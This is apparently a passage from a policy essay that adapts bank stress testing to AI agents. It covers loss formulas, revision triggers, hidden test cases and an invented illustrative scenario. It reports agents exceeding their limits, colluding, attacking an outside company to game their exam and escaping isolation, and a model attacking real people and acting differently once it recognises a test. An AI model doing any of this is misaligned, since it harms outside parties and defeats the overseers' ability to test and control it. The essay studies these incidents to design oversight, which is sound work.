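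A useful AI scenario is still possible. The Federal Reserve does not state a probability for the recession in its stress scenario, and its share price assumptions have gone beyond the historical record. The issuer of an AI scenario can start from the one event, make each number worse by a stated amount and let readers dispute that amount. Waiting for a better record could be risky. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

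### A way to calculate the damage

SaferAI's models show that people can calculate expected damage for ordinary cybercrime, where there are cases to count. Nagaraj and Lee try to extend the bank formula to AI agents in general. A bank's expected loss on a loan is:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed

Their version for an agent is:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

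Reach is how many accounts, records or systems the agent could affect. Severity depends on how much of the damage people can undo. If a company has an 80 percent chance of noticing a harmful action in time and a 50 percent chance of repairing the damage once it has noticed, it can expect to undo 40 percent of the damage.

The chance of a harmful action grows with the length of the task. If each step has a chance h of going wrong and the agent takes T steps before anyone checks its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

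1 − (1 − h)^T

If each step carries a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk is 9.5 percent after 100 steps and 63 percent after 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double, 18 percent after 200 steps. Even so, an agent working alone for a week is riskier than one that somebody checks every hour.

A worse problem is that the three factors rise together. An attacker who gets control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them and uses the agent's access to reach further. Suppose an agent works in ordinary conditions 90 percent of the time, with a 1 percent chance of a harmful action that costs $1 million. The other 10 percent of the time it is under attack, with a 50 percent chance of a harmful action that costs $20 million. Multiplying the average chance (5.9 percent) by the average cost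 ($2.9 million) gives an expected loss of about $170,000. The true figure is about $1 million, nearly six times as much. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks accounted for 98 percent of the worst cases although they occurred in 3 percent of all cases. They chose the inputs to illustrate the effect and did not estimate them from real systems.

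The deepest objection to the comparison is that an AI test has no natural equivalent of a capital ratio. A bank can hold capital against a loss because both are measured in money. An AI agent might leak medical records, delete a company's files and break a law, and there is no agreed way to measure all three harms on one scale. Some harm is also permanent, since no reserve can make leaked records private again. The result of an AI test would therefore have to be a set of safeguards that are good enough for the system in question.

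Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, however much a developer spends on detection. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot catch an irreversible action before it happens. A clerk who must approve every payment does catch bad ones before they go out, though Nagaraj and Lee would presumably count the clerk as prevention. The theorem is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the attack went on for days and better monitoring could have cut it short, as Martin's criticism implies.

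The cyber tests offer the best reply to the objection about capital, since they measure recovery mainly in hours and lost data. An AI test could report how long agents ran unnoticed and how many outside systems they reached. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. A regulator could require something similar, in place of a capital buffer, of a developer that did badly on the test.

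### Revision at the speed of the hazard

Bank supervisors revise their scenarios every year or two, and loan books rarely change much faster than that, but AI agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

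Both changes took seven months. Under the American stress test's new calendar, nearly nine months will pass between the date of a bank's balance sheet and the bank's test result. An AI test on that calendar would have produced results in October for agents from the previous winter, which failed more than half of the tasks their successors could finish.

The figures measure success at research, not danger. OpenAI's agents also improved unevenly. In October they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A scenario about one ability might stay current for a year while one about another became outdated in a few months.

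Some parts of a scenario also go out of date faster than others. A story in which agents attack an outside company to pass a test could stay useful for years, much as a recession scenario does. The developer can rerun the test on each new model without changing the story. The issuer's assumptions about what agents can do, such as how many can work together or how long they can go without help, go out of date sooner. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed in this way, because nobody updated its assumptions even though it used new data each quarter.

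A fixed revision date would not have been enough in 2026. The first unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents appeared on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Agents took over an internal service on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests, but the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. The alert that exposed the whole episode came 68 days after the first message, an interval that could easily fall between two editions of a yearly or even a quarterly scenario.

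An issuer could instead let certain events force a revision, but somebody has to recognise those events. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the message exchange and the internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the exchange or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. A trigger like "a serious precursor" would have failed because nobody had judged the precursor to be serious. "Agents communicated when they should have been isolated" would have worked better, since it depends only on a fact.

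### Models that recognise the test

A bank that has seen the scenario can change which assets it holds, whereas an AI model might behave differently only while the test lasts. The model might recognize the test because it read the scenario in its training data, because its developer trained it on similar cases, or because the situation looks artificial.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The researchers restarted it from a summary of its work just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated everything that followed. Separately, they asked the model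 whether an attack would do harm.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers had it resume the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm. A developer's questionnaire, or a model's own answers, would therefore be poor evidence in a common test.

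The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that it might be being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Recognising a test can thus make a model behave worse or better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 used the idea that its target was simulated as a reason to attack, while a model that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to hold back. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation is not real, partly because some models say the same thing in ordinary use. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

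Publishing the scenario could make the problem worse by helping models recognise it as a test. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the runs it does not recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises 30 percent of the runs, the measured attack rate is 14 percent. If publication raises recognition to 90 percent, the measured rate drops to 2 percent, although the model is as dangerous as before.

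Nagaraj and Lee say banking has no equivalent to a model that behaves better when watched. The cheap hedges that some American banks bought in the 2010s come fairly close, since they worked only in the test. But banks chose to buy those hedges, and supervisors could find them on the books, whereas a model can behave better when watched without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know.

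The obvious remedy is to publish the story and keep the test cases secret, roughly as the Federal Reserve keeps the date of its market shock secret. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated situations on the theme of the AISI incident. An issuer could give every developer the same hidden set of such cases and replace it regularly. A developer could still train its model on the published theme, which would be welcome if the good behaviour carried over to cases the model had not seen. The gap between Mythos 5's statements and its actions suggests that it might not, and that the hidden cases should be long tasks instead of questions.

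A second worry is that published misuse scenarios could help criminals, whereas a supervisor who describes a recession does not make one more likely. Criminals would learn nothing new from a story in which attackers use a chatbot against a hospital, but a loss model that shows at which step the chatbot helps most would also show them which safeguard to defeat. It is hard to say how much such a document would add to what skilled attackers already know. It is safer to publish who attacks, what they want and how much damage they do, and to withhold the steps of the attack.

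As banks complained, outsiders cannot check a secret model. The METR investigation offers a partial answer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and could remove confidential details, but they report that it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Independent reviewers could check the hidden parts of a common scenario on similar terms.

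### Scenarios that nobody can list in advance

Other researchers have borrowed from financial supervision for narrower purposes. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, for example, Yalta and Yalta (2026) propose that a regulator cap the risk in an AI system's training data and let the developer choose the mix of data within the cap, much as a bank chooses its loans. Nagaraj and Lee compare AI directly with stress testing and take a mostly unfavourable view of common scenarios.

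They find that the organisational side of bank supervision applies well to AI. A firm can keep a register of its AI agents, rank them by how much irreversible damage they could do, and have independent staff try to break them. Severe scenarios are harder to adapt because, in their view, analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance. They therefore favour the reverse stress test.

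The Hugging Face incident supports them to a point. In 2025, few people would have listed a scenario in which hundreds of agents attack another company to find out how their exam is marked. But a reverse test would have caught it only if someone at OpenAI had thought of it, and OpenAI's staff did not understand the early signs even when they saw them. A developer also has the same reason as a bank to imagine a convenient scenario.

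Now that the incident has happened, issuers can add it to the list. A common scenario would suit known kinds of events, where the aim is to compare developers. Each developer could add a reverse stress test for dangers that only it is in a position to see. Lloyd's of London already combines common scenarios with reverse stress tests for its insurers.

Nagaraj and Lee's other main concern is that many firms will run agents built on the same underlying model, so one fault would hit all of them at once. They add that using different models would not fully solve the problem, because agents that follow each other's lead can still fail together. In a small example from OpenAI's account, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A scenario about a single agent, however capable,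 would miss this kind of interaction.

### An illustration: agents attack an outside company

The following invented example shows what a common AI harm scenario could look like in about a page. No issuer has proposed it, and all the numbers are made up except those marked as coming from July 2026.

**Version.** 1.0, dated 15 January 2027. The issuer will replace it by 15 July 2027 at the latest.

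In this story, a developer tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model by running thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. Some of the test tasks are impossible. The agents find a way to communicate, reach the internet and break into an outside company that stores data for 4,000 businesses, to look for anything that would help them pass. They copy customers' records, and the company has to shut down its service to remove them.

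**Severity.**

| Quantity | July 2026 | Scenario | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the attack | About 700 | 1,400 | Doubled, by judgement |
| Time until someone stops the attack | 2 days by the victim; 9 days until the developer connected its agents to it | 5 days | Between the two |
| Shutdown of a service | About 4 days, at OpenAI itself | 4 days | Same length, moved to the outside company |
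| Customers whose data the agents copy | None beyond test solutions in five datasets | 1,000 businesses | No precedent; judgement |

The agents copy the data of 200 customers a day, and each copied set costs $60,000 to deal with. If the attack lasts more than two days, the company shuts down for four days, and 2,000 of its customers each lose $5,000 a day. The company's own clean-up costs $20 million.

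- Copied data: 200 × 5 × $60,000 = $60 million
- Shutdown: 2,000 × 4 × $5,000 = $40 million
- Clean-up: $20 million
- Total: $120 million

If a developer could stop its agents after one day, they would cause $12 million of data losses and no shutdown, for a total of $32 million including clean-up. The gap between this and the $120 million loss gives the issuer a reason to focus on how quickly developers can stop their agents. Even $120 million is far below the $1 billion threshold in California's law. To reach that threshold, the issuer would have to assume an outside company more than eight times as large, or much worse behaviour from the agents. Either change would make the scenario less like the one event that supports it.

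**What each developer reports.**

- How often its agents attacked a target outside their task, in at least 1,000 runs of the hidden test cases, and in what share of the runs the model wrote that it might be in a test.
- How long its staff took to notice and stop a set of harmless practice agents, on a day they did not know in advance.
- The damage from the loss chain, using that time in place of the five days.
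- Which models it tests in this way, and with which safeguards switched on.
- Every case since the last version in which agents communicated or reached the internet without permission, however minor it seemed.

The number of runs matters because finding no attacks in a small test is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The true rate could still be about 7 percent after 43 runs with no attacks, but is probably below 0.3 percent after 1,000. The last two items draw on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which lists the kind of facts METR wants investigators to establish after an incident.

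The issuer should keep the attack rate and the damage separate. The rate is likely to be too low whenever the model has recognised the test, and multiplying the two to get an expected loss would hide that. Instead of having to hold a capital buffer, a developer that took more than a day to stop the practice agents would not be allowed to run large security tests until it had improved.

The issuer publishes the story, the severity table, the loss chain and each developer's results. It withholds the test cases, the details of the simulated company's weaknesses and the date of the drill. Independent reviewers see all of this material and publish their opinion on whether the withheld test cases match the story and are equally hard from one version to the next.

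**Early revision.** The issuer has 30 days to publish a new version if any of these things happens:

- A real incident exceeds any number in the severity table.
- The best agents' success rate on an agreed set of long tasks rises by half from its level on the version date.
- Models write that they might be in a test in more than a fifth of the hidden runs.
- Any developer reports that agents communicated when they should have been isolated.

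The events of 2026 give a rough check on these triggers. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the second trigger would have fired in that period. The fourth could have fired in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if the team that noticed the agents' messages had been required to report them. OpenAI later found other, rare cases in its training runs, so the fourth trigger might also fire too often for the issuer to keep up. If so, the issuer would do better to collect the reports and revise once a quarter than to drop the duty to report.
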